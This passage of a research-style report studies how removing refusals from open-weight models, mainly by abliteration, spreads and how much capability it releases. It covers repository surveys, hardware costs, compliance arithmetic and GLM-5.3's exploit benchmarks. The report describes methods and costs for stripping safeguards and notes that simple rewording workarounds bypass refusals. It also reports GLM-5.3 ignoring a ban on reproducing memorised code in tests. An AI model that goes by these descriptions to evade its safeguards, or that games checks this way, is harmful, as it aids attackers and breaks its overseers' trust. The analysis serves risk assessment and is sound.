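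His mistakes also show that when a stranger's quantised copy behaves oddly, abliteration may not be the cause. In a pilot, he compared an original and an abliterated model quantised with different software, and got a striking result about doubt that mostly disappeared when he used unquantised models. Later he found that the hobbyist's copy of Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled the instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it.

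### Very large models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for models larger than those they tested. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about forty times as many. Most leading models now also use a different design, mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Refusal might be harder to suppress if it were spread across hundreds of experts.

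The mixture-of-experts design has not offered much protection so far. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found a usable refusal direction in all three models they studied, and suppressing it led the models to answer between 65% and 95% of harmful requests. Refusal was spread unevenly, and a direction taken from a single expert could achieve 78% of the full effect on average. The models were small by current standards, and the newest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

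Some evidence comes from much larger models. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) covers refusal-removal experiments on 24 models from ten developers, the largest with a trillion parameters. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning stripped the safeguards from the large model DeepSeek-R1 without lowering the quality of its answers. According to a second-hand account in Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an April 2026 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached a similar result for less than $500 of computing.

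*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) compares recent open-weight models with their predecessors and finds that the newer models are not consistently more resistant to refusal removal.

There is little public evidence about how well abliteration works on the largest open-weight models. Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in CTC Sentinel in July 2026 that abliteration becomes more difficult as models grow and often degrades the largest ones. He said it was not publicly known whether the newest of these would resist it, and that he knew of no major developer that had published an attempt to remove refusals from its own model before release. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 have appeared since then, but the advertisements for them are poor evidence of how completely the refusals are gone or what else the edit changed.

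## How do modified models spread, and who can run them?

Most uncensored models are much smaller than GLM-5.3, and most of the files people download are copies made by someone other than the person who altered the model. The fullest account of how uncensored models spread is the 10a Labs survey by Garcia and colleagues, which covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and follows the models from Hugging Face into the programs that use them.

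### What 10a Labs counted

Garcia and colleagues searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that do so only in some contexts. The terms included Chinese and Japanese equivalents. They also collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. In total, they found 17,727 candidate repositories, pages that each hold the files for a model or dataset.

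GPT-5 then sorted the candidates. It labelled 3,471 as "original uncensored models", meaning that the account had altered the model itself. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of already-altered models, 547 were merges with other models, and 178 were datasets classed as malicious. GPT-5 rejected the other 5,367 as false positives. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so the remaining 12,360 repositories make up well under 1% of the site.

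At least 1,055 accounts altered models, and the 22 most productive made 31% of the altered models. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest made 2,905, or 36%. It calls itself a team, has automated part of the work and takes requests in public discussions, of which users have opened about 3,000. The second made 936 copies. The third, which belongs to the student in Cyprus, made 364. The student claims to be part of the first account's team, so the first and third accounts may be one operation that made 40% of all copies.

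Altered models have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the spread is very uneven. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 models, or more than nine per model. The other 3,279 models averaged fewer than two, and many probably had none. Garcia and colleagues argue that a model nobody has quantised is not really available to most people who build applications. If so, the number of altered models considerably overstates how many are in circulation.

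### From Mistral's model to other people's programs

The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Venice.ai commissioned a modified version from Hartford, who used both fine-tuning and abliteration. Venice reports that this version refused only 2.2% of requests in a censorship test.

At the usual two bytes per parameter, the altered model took up about 48 GB, more than even the best gaming graphics card can hold. Repackagers, including the two largest accounts in the survey, quantised it, which at roughly half a byte per parameter shrinks it to about 13 GB, small enough for one card. Programmers then built chatbots, coding assistants and security tools on it. Some of the 77 programs that Garcia and colleagues found use Venice's web service instead of a downloaded file, and the survey doesn't separate the two groups.

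Many programmers get models without visiting Hugging Face. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, has its own registry, and the instructions for 43% of the 1,643 programs in the survey mention it. Only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Hartford's Dolphin models appear in 499 programs. Garcia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' place in Ollama's registry.

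If Hartford deleted his upload of the Venice model, quantised copies would still work, because each contains a complete set of weights. Anyone who had one could post it again under a new name. A hub would also have difficulty finding all the copies, because quantising a model changes every part of the file, and a search for files identical to the deleted one would miss them.

There is less direct evidence that removed models persist elsewhere than the survey suggests. After Garcia and colleagues collected their data, the second-largest repackager's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face. They write that its 936 copies persist elsewhere, but they don't report checking how many do. Popular models that several people had repackaged are very likely still available, but an obscure model with only one quantised copy may well have become harder to get.

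### What people built with them

Garcia and colleagues found the 1,643 programs by searching GitHub and sorting 44,705 candidates. Most of these projects are small. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each.

The survey classed 411 programs as explicitly malicious, but it found only 257 security tools and nine programs dedicated to generating malware. Even if all 266 were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 came from other categories, such as chatbots. Some of those could be fraud tools, but the number makes more sense if GPT-5 often applied the survey's loosest test, whether the content exploited the absence of safeguards.

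A further 110 programs mention the messaging app Telegram. Their developers can connect an uncensored model to an ordinary chat account, so people can talk to it without installing anything or even knowing which model they are using.

### The rise after automation

In the 22 months before Heretic automated abliteration in November 2025, hobbyists published about 89 newly altered models a month. In the following four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had ever altered a model rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days.

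Heretic accounts for only part of the increase. About 55% of new models after its release were made with it. Roughly 150 a month were made in other ways, still well above the earlier 89 a month. Interest was apparently growing anyway, or there were more models worth altering. Heretic's true share could be higher, because 38% of the altered models in the whole survey had no label identifying a specific tool.

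The researchers' method may exaggerate the rise. They dated each repository by when it went online but could count only those that still existed when they searched, and older ones had had more time to disappear. Heretic's models may also be easier to find, since many carry its name as a tag. These effects are unlikely to explain most of the nearly fourfold increase.

The number of programs that use uncensored models was already growing before Heretic's release. Programmers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and growth sped up from mid-2025. Garcia and colleagues link this to Ollama, which was making models much easier to install. The timing fits, but programs that use any kind of AI were probably multiplying too. The figures end too soon after the release to show whether the extra models led to more programs.

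Hobbyists alter whatever models are popular. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for most of the rise. Garcia and colleagues found little sign that people had deliberately switched to Chinese models.

### Why the totals differ

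Other published totals are far below the 12,360 repositories that Garcia and colleagues' survey had found by March. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker put the July total at more than 6,500, including models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". Tags are optional, so a search that relies on them probably misses many copies.

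*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which predates Garcia and colleagues' study, found almost as many uncensored models. It identified about 11,000 by tracing which models people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others. This method can find uncensored models whose names don't show that they are uncensored. Sokhansanj's survey, published a month later, used keywords and covered 8,608 models.

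The 3,471 figure is the most useful for estimating how many models hobbyists have altered, though it counts repositories, so the same weights posted on two pages count twice. The larger total is better for judging how much a hub would have to delete. Neither figure covers private repositories or the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, where there may be many more.

As with the programs, nobody checked GPT-5's sorting of the repositories by hand, which adds uncertainty. If 5% of the repositories it labelled as copies were actually newly altered models, the number of altered models would rise by 12%, to about 3,880, and the average number of copies per model would fall from 2.4 to 2.0. The finding that a few accounts make most of the copies is more reliable, because an account that posts thousands of quantised files is hard to misclassify.

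Neither these totals nor download counts give the number of users. One enthusiast may download twenty models in a weekend, and an automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts. Thousands of people can also use a single downloaded copy through a Telegram bot. Hugging Face's counter doesn't include downloads from Ollama or copies that people pass on to each other.

Download figures show that repackagers have become important to open-weight models in general. Hugging Face (2026) reports that unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original. This category includes quantised copies of uncensored models, but also many harmless files.

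### What fits on a home computer

Models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, the easiest to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card, make up 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now use Heretic and run the modified model. That is plausible for a small model but not for the models at the top of the rankings.

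Memory is the main limit on who can run these models. To run quickly, a model needs all its weights in the graphics card's memory, along with some working space. Epoch AI calculated what would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory that then cost less than $2,500. It allowed about 7 GB for a record of the conversation so far and 2 GB for other software, leaving 23 GB for weights. A model quantised to four bits needs about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the largest that fits has roughly 40 billion parameters.

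The table applies the same 0.54 bytes to models of different sizes. The last column counts only the memory for weights, so the largest models would need more cards than it shows.

| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the commonest range | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 |
| Venice's Dolphin model | 24 billion | 13 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 407 GB | 13 |
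| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 1,620 GB | 51 |

The figure for GLM-5.2 comes from *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (goniomma.pages.dev, 2026), which also says the model uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes the model faster, but it still needs memory for all its parameters because the next token may use different ones. A hobbyist could keep most of the weights in a workstation's RAM or quantise them more heavily, but Epoch AI says these workarounds usually reduce speed or quality a lot.

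The largest open-weight models are also moving further out of reach. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, was almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one graphics card matched the leading closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, just over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences.

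That is Epoch AI's latest direct estimate, but its later data allow a rough update. On Epoch's capabilities index, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scored 144.9, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025. This implies a lag of at least ten months. The estimate is very uncertain because the Qwen model's plausible range runs from below o3-mini to above GPT-5. Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a quantised copy run at home may do somewhat worse.

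A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from the same month scored only 1.2 points higher than the 35-billion-parameter one. At least on these tests, a hobbyist limited to a single graphics card loses little performance.

Small open models may lag further behind leading models than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch warns that their developers are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models of any size lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

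Long tasks also need more memory. Epoch's limit of 40 billion parameters assumes a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, but models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens in one answer. The record of the conversation then takes up 16 GB, which lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters. A home user may therefore have to choose between running a larger model and leaving enough memory for a long task, such as hacking that takes many steps.

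### Paying someone else to run the model

None of this matters to someone who pays a company to run the model. Venice offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4, and sells uncensored models alongside them. Garcia and colleagues list Venice's main uncensored text model at $0.20 per million input tokens and one for role-play at $0.50. Venice also offers a small GLM model altered with Heretic, so it benefits from hobbyists' tools as well as from the model it paid for. Its Dolphin model can run on a good home computer, so paying Venice to run it mostly saves people the cost and trouble of setting one up.

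The start-up Abliteration does more to widen access, because it hosts an altered GLM-5.3. If that model is close to GLM-5.2 in size, very few people could run it at home at a useful speed.

The company's product page, *abliterated-model*, listed a price of about $5 per million tokens for an earlier model. At that rate, the $2,500 that would have bought an RTX 5090 pays for 500 million tokens. Wright quotes the company's claim that it changes only refusals and that the model's reasoning and coding "carry over unchanged". Fafuła's stock-picking results are a good reason to doubt that the company can be sure of this.

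A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and cannot produce images or video. Customers largely decide on any other limits. On its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company advertises to security testers, content moderators and defence contractors, among others. It offers them an optional control layer that uses rules the customer writes to allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or escalate it for review.

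Optional rules make sense for a bank that wants to control what its staff or chatbots do, but they don't protect against a customer who intends to commit a crime, since that customer can leave them off. By default, Abliteration also keeps no prompts or answers, only details such as token counts, times and error codes. Privacy-minded customers will like this, but it means the company cannot go back through an account's conversations to look for misuse, which is one of OpenAI's main safeguards for ChatGPT.

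## How much capability does removing refusals release?

An uncensored model is more useful than the original only for requests the original would have refused, whether someone runs it at home or pays a company to host it. How much more useful it is depends on how often the original refused and how much of its ability the model keeps after being altered.

Suppose a model has a capability ceiling of 40% on one kind of harmful task and complies with 10% of requests, so its effective capability is 4%. Removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% but slightly damages the model, lowering the ceiling to 37%. Effective capability is then about 35%, nearly nine times as high. If the original model had complied with 80% of requests, its effective capability would have been 32%, and the same alteration would have added only about three points.

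More generally, if the original model has ceiling C and compliance rate r, and the altered model has C′ and r′, the alteration multiplies effective capability by (C′/C) × (r′/r). Since r′ can't exceed 100%, this factor can't exceed 1/r unless the alteration also raises the model's ceiling. For a model that already complies half the time, that limit is a doubling of effective capability.

The alteration can also make a model less useful. In the example with 80% compliance, the user ends up worse off if the ceiling falls below 33.7%, because 0.337 × 0.95 is the 32% they started with. In the example with 10% compliance, the ceiling would have to fall to about 4% before the user was worse off. A badly damaged uncensored model may therefore still be more useful to a criminal than an original that refuses nearly everything.

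This arithmetic treats a task as one request, but breaking into a network might take ten. If each refusal is independent of the others, a model that complies with 90% of requests will comply with all ten only 35% of the time, compared with 90% of the time for a model that complies with 99%. Occasional refusals could therefore hold back a lot of capability on long tasks. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a model that helps with the first step will usually help with the next.

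### Llama 3 with and without its refusals

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the most direct attempt to measure these quantities. It uses "safety gap" to mean the difference in effective capability between an original model and the same model without its safeguards.

Ideally, the researchers would have asked each model for dangerous help and had experts grade the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be risky, so they estimated the capability ceiling and the compliance rate separately.

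To measure the ceiling, they used nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge that is also relevant to weapons and attacks. They recorded which of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, so they got an answer even when the model's most likely reply was a refusal. To measure compliance, they had one language model generate 1,111 openly harmful questions and another judge whether each reply complied.

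They applied this to five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed these scores. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology questions, while altered versions complied with up to 95%.

Multiplying the two gives an effective capability below 5% for most of the originals, whatever their size. If an altered model complies 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 52% for the smallest model and 81% for the largest. A developer who tested only the originals would see little change with size and might conclude that the larger models were no riskier. Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

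The "effective capability" measure probably understates how much model size matters. The questions have four options, so a model that always complied but guessed at random would still score 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, scores double from about 40% for the smallest Llama to about 80% for the largest, while the raw scores rise by only about half.

The original Llama 3.3 70B complied much more often than the other four original models, so removing its refusals released less capability.

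The researchers also checked for damage by having a language model grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning to remove refusals typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration made almost no difference. The multiple-choice scores had not revealed the damage from fine-tuning, so C′ can be lower than an exam suggests. The abliteration result covers only models with up to 70 billion parameters, because the team couldn't abliterate the 405-billion-parameter model with its hardware and software. Trivia questions also wouldn't reveal changed decisions like those Fafuła found in abliterated models that picked stocks.

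The study establishes fairly well that refusal training in these two model families hid knowledge without removing it. Its percentages don't measure the chance that someone could build a weapon. The accuracy questions were harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions. Picking the right option from four is also much easier than guiding a novice through weeks of laboratory work.

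### The models that hobbyists publish

Dombrowski and colleagues altered the models they studied, while Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 models that other people had altered and posted on Hugging Face. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe prompts on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

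If the ceiling stays the same, that is about a fourfold rise in effective capability. The rise is much smaller than in most of the Llama models, partly because Sokhansanj's original models complied more often. The altered models still failed to comply with a fifth of the prompts. Hobbyists' work may be less thorough than a laboratory's, but the two studies used different questions, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

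Removing refusals raises compliance less for a user who keeps trying. If three attempts at the same request were independent, an original model that complied 19.2% of the time would comply at least once in 47% of cases and an altered model in 99%, so the fourfold advantage would shrink to about twofold. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse it again, so the true advantage is probably between twofold and fourfold.

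Sokhansanj found that compliance did not depend on model size. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a home computer, complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion. This finding covers only willingness to answer, and the smaller models still give worse answers. That limit is not completely firm, since Sokhansanj also cites researchers who combined an uncensored model with a more capable one that still had its safeguards.

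In July 2026, Adam Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, published a pilot test of how readily AI models assist terrorists. It listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, including 23 open-weight ones. It graded nearly 2,500 replies, each to a single message, and counted 57% as full refusals. Another 15% were what it called hedged compliance, in which the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. A test that looked only for a warning would have counted those replies as refusals.

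The 27 included two uncensored models that hobbyists had made and posted on public sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The other 25 models did not refuse outright about 39% of the time, assuming each model gave the same number of replies. By this rough estimate, removing refusals would make models comply about two and a half times as often. But the comparison mixes very different models, and it would be much better to compare each altered model with its own original.

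Compliance varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. By the 1/r rule, removing refusals could multiply effective capability by up to 5 for explosives but by at most 1.5 for the other subjects. Changing a request's stated purpose also changed compliance substantially, even when the technical content stayed the same. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask, which seems right.

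### Who made GLM-5.3 good at hacking

Most of these studies cover either models that are weak by current standards or requests for information. GLM-5.3 is a better guide to the present because it can carry out attacks as well as describe them, and several organisations have tested it.

Z.ai developed GLM-5.3's hacking ability without any contribution from hobbyists. The company built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and, in its description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training. It also calls the hacking ability "emergent" and writes that it grew faster than expected. However, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

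Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploit-building tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute reached the same conclusion in an evaluation it published on October 30, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) collects the September results from CAISI and from Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. ExploitGym, ExploitBench and Anthropic's binary exploitation test all measure how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks.

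| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (CAISI) | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| ExploitGym (CAISI) | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) | Complete exploits only |
| Binary exploitation (Anthropic) | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) | Complete takeovers of a program's execution |

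CAISI concluded that GLM-5.3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, about four months behind on a combined measure. Barry put it six to seven months behind. Anthropic found it nearly level with Mythos Preview. These results are compatible, because Mythos Preview was already five months old. The best American score probably came from a newer model, since CAISI had given Mythos Preview only 57.2 on ExploitBench in July. The difference Anthropic found, six exploits in 410 attempts, is also small enough to be due to chance.

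GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's binary exploitation test. Removing its refusals would have made it comply more often but would not have given it this ability. Anyone who wanted an open-weight model that had it needed to wait for Z.ai to train a better one, unless hobbyists could have done that training themselves.

CAISI's scores allow a rougher comparison on a benchmark where GLM-5.2 did have some ability. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 in July and GLM-5.3 a score of 61.1 in September. If CAISI scored both models the same way, the original GLM-5.3 would need to comply with more than 35% of requests (21.4 ÷ 61.1) to be more useful than a GLM-5.2 that never refused.

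In a less formal test, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. An expert ran this single session, so it doesn't show how often a less skilled person would succeed.

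Test scores may also exaggerate how well the model would do against unfamiliar software. The security company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so this gives more reason to doubt the absolute scores than to doubt the comparison between models.

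### How much GLM-5.3's refusals held back

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights.

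Fasano and colleagues tested how well the refusals worked, then abliterated the model themselves. This cost about $4,400 in computing, though they estimate that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The table compares their results, as Vonk reports them, with Irregular's. The last column shows the resulting rise in effective capability, assuming the ceiling stays the same.

| Type of test | Original complied | Altered model complied | Possible gain |
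|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests | Under 10% | 88% to 98% | About ninefold or more |
| Simulated attacks, using simple workarounds on the original | 64% to 92% | 100% | 1.1 to 1.6 times |
| Irregular's 13 attack scenarios | 100% | Not tested | None |

GLM-5.3's refusals of clearly harmful requests were fairly strong, so someone who asked openly for help with a crime would have got very little from the original model and a great deal from the altered version. Even an abliterated GLM-5.2 might have been more useful to them than the original GLM-5.3, whose figure of under 10% is well below the 35% break-even point.

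But people planning a serious attack have no reason to be so candid. The workarounds in the middle row released most of the capability that abliteration did, without changing the weights. The overall pattern is clear enough, though the percentages are approximate because Fasano and colleagues ran each method only 50 times.

Irregular's result supports the same conclusion. It tested the official, unaltered release of GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them, so hobbyists could not have made it more compliant there. It completed three at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines on a simulated network, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. When CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits either.

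Removing GLM-5.3's refusals therefore releases a lot of capability to people who ask bluntly and rather little to people who word their requests carefully. Those who ask bluntly may well be the larger group, and they include impulsive and unskilled people for whom a refusal is a real obstacle. Most of the people who could do serious damage with a hacking model probably word their requests carefully.

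The altered model's maximum capability is less certain. Anthropic found no drop on science questions after abliteration. This suggests that the model kept its knowledge, but it doesn't rule out worse performance on long hacking tasks, in which one bad decision can ruin hours of work.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk notes that Anthropic's report doesn't mention Z.ai's two-week delay and ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but it refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests in their own tests, so "without durable safeguards" would have been a fair description.

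Anthropic's interest doesn't make the findings wrong. CAISI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all found substantial hacking ability, and Z.ai itself advertised it. The exact compliance figures depend more on Anthropic, though Irregular's result suggests that they are not exaggerated for hacking tasks. Anthropic's comparison with its own products deserves more caution. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but two of their three methods are impossible on Claude because Anthropic controls access to it. The comparison therefore supports keeping weights private, but it is weak evidence of which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

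### Models that never learned to refuse

Some developers, including Meta with Llama 3 and Alibaba with Qwen 2.5, publish a pretrained model alongside the finished assistant. OpenAI published only the finished versions of gpt-oss. A pretrained model has had no refusal training to remove, so anyone can fine-tune it on ordinary instructions and get an assistant that seldom refuses, much as Hartford did with his early models.

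When a good pretrained model is public, removing refusals from the assistant version releases less capability than it appears to, because much of the knowledge was already available in a model that had not been trained to refuse. It would be odd to blame hobbyists for exposing knowledge that the developer had already published without safeguards.

This argument was stronger a few years ago, when pretraining supplied a larger share of what models could do. GLM-5.3 scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 on CAISI's exploit test, though both were built from the same pretrained model. If Z.ai published only that pretrained model, people would get none of the later training that produced the gain. A hobbyist who abliterates the finished GLM-5.3 keeps nearly all of it. As developers rely more on later training, pretrained models provide less of the finished models' capability, so the refusals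 in finished models protect more that people couldn't get from the pretrained versions.

### Is the information available anyway?

The usual objection to worrying about uncensored models is that they only repeat what is already on the internet or in a library. If someone could find the same instructions with a search engine, a model that supplies them adds little danger, however often it complies. Testing this objection requires measuring uplift, which is what users get from a model beyond what they could have managed without it. Effective capability is a broader measure that also includes what they could have found elsewhere.

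Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a careful version of the objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and existing technology such as search engines already make possible. Their framework has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
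2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also thought much of the disagreement arose because researchers had examined different steps and made different assumptions. For example, showing that a model knows about a pathogen does not establish that it adds risk, because the same information may be in a textbook. The model could still add risk if a novice could not use the textbook alone.

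A developer who publishes an open-weight model adds capability compared with a world in which nobody had published it. Hobbyists who then remove its refusals usually add much less, because people can already use the original, every known workaround and every earlier uncensored model. If a user can already download ten uncensored versions of Qwen, an eleventh adds almost nothing. Even the first uncensored version adds little except for people who couldn't have removed the refusals themselves, or wouldn't have bothered.

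In its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure uplift by comparing models with web search. For a given request, it had an AI agent run equivalent searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. It then graded how much further the model's answer went. By this standard, about a third of all replies gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

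This is useful evidence against the objection in its simplest form, though "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet when each model gave around 90 replies. The category is also very broad. Hadley's example of usable instructions concerns explosives, which are much easier to make than biological weapons, so the result shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the biological risk by much. An automated search may also miss things that a determined person would find over several weeks.

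The result also counts against putting most of the blame on hobbyists. Only two of the 27 models were uncensored versions, so at least 13 of the 15 models that beat web search, and at least seven of the nine that gave usable instructions, still had their original safeguards.

Hadley also replies that the objection only covers cases where one piece of information is decisive. Someone drifting towards violence may get more from a patient assistant that corrects their mistakes, answers follow-up questions and takes the plan seriously, and many small nudges can add up over a long conversation. An uncensored model at home would be well suited to this, because no company can read the conversation or close the account. This is plausible, but the pilot graded single replies, so it can't show how large the effect is.

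The objection is weakest for hacking. GLM-5.3 can spend a day looking for unknown flaws in a browser and then write the attack, while a search engine can only find an explanation of how exploits work. Few people have the skill to do this work, so the model should be compared with other models and with hired experts. GLM-5.2 built no complete exploits on Anthropic's binary exploitation test, and Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai's release gave the public a capability it didn't have before. Defenders gained it too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, and whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends partly on how quickly people fix the flaws that such models find.

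The "available anyway" argument can be applied to models as well as information. A column on the security and law site Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk, and that they should therefore spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing computer systems. Securing systems is good advice either way. But GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, so it will be some time before everyone has such a model on their desk. Keeping a model's weights private can also give defenders more time to prepare. Refusals in a model with public weights give them much less, since hobbyists had altered GLM-5.3 within days.

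## Can hobbyists make a released model more capable?

Hobbyists had the weights of GLM-5.2 from June 2026, so in principle they could have trained better hacking skills into it instead of waiting until August for Z.ai to release GLM-5.3. They would have needed suitable training tasks, a lot of computing power and people who knew how to use both. Abliteration takes much less of all three, but it only raises the compliance rate. To raise the capability ceiling, a hobbyist has to teach the model something new or give it better tools. The usual methods are fine-tuning on specialist data, merging several models, training on a stronger model's answers, reinforcement learning, and connecting the model to other software.

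### What public fine-tunes and merges add

People have published a very large number of fine-tuned models, but there are few independent comparisons with the originals. Two useful ones cover small models and ordinary tests, and neither covers hacking or weapons.

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 public models that people had fine-tuned from four originals. The 2,500 test questions covered general knowledge, reasoning, programming and maths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

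| Original model | Best official version | Average public version | Best public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.6 | 58.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.3 | 59.9 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 43.1 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 60.1 | 74.7 |

A public version picked at random scored 11 to 18 points lower than the official one. Kahana and colleagues call the vast majority of uploads low-quality or broken. Some of the makers, though, were probably trying to improve qualities that these questions don't measure, such as livelier role-play.

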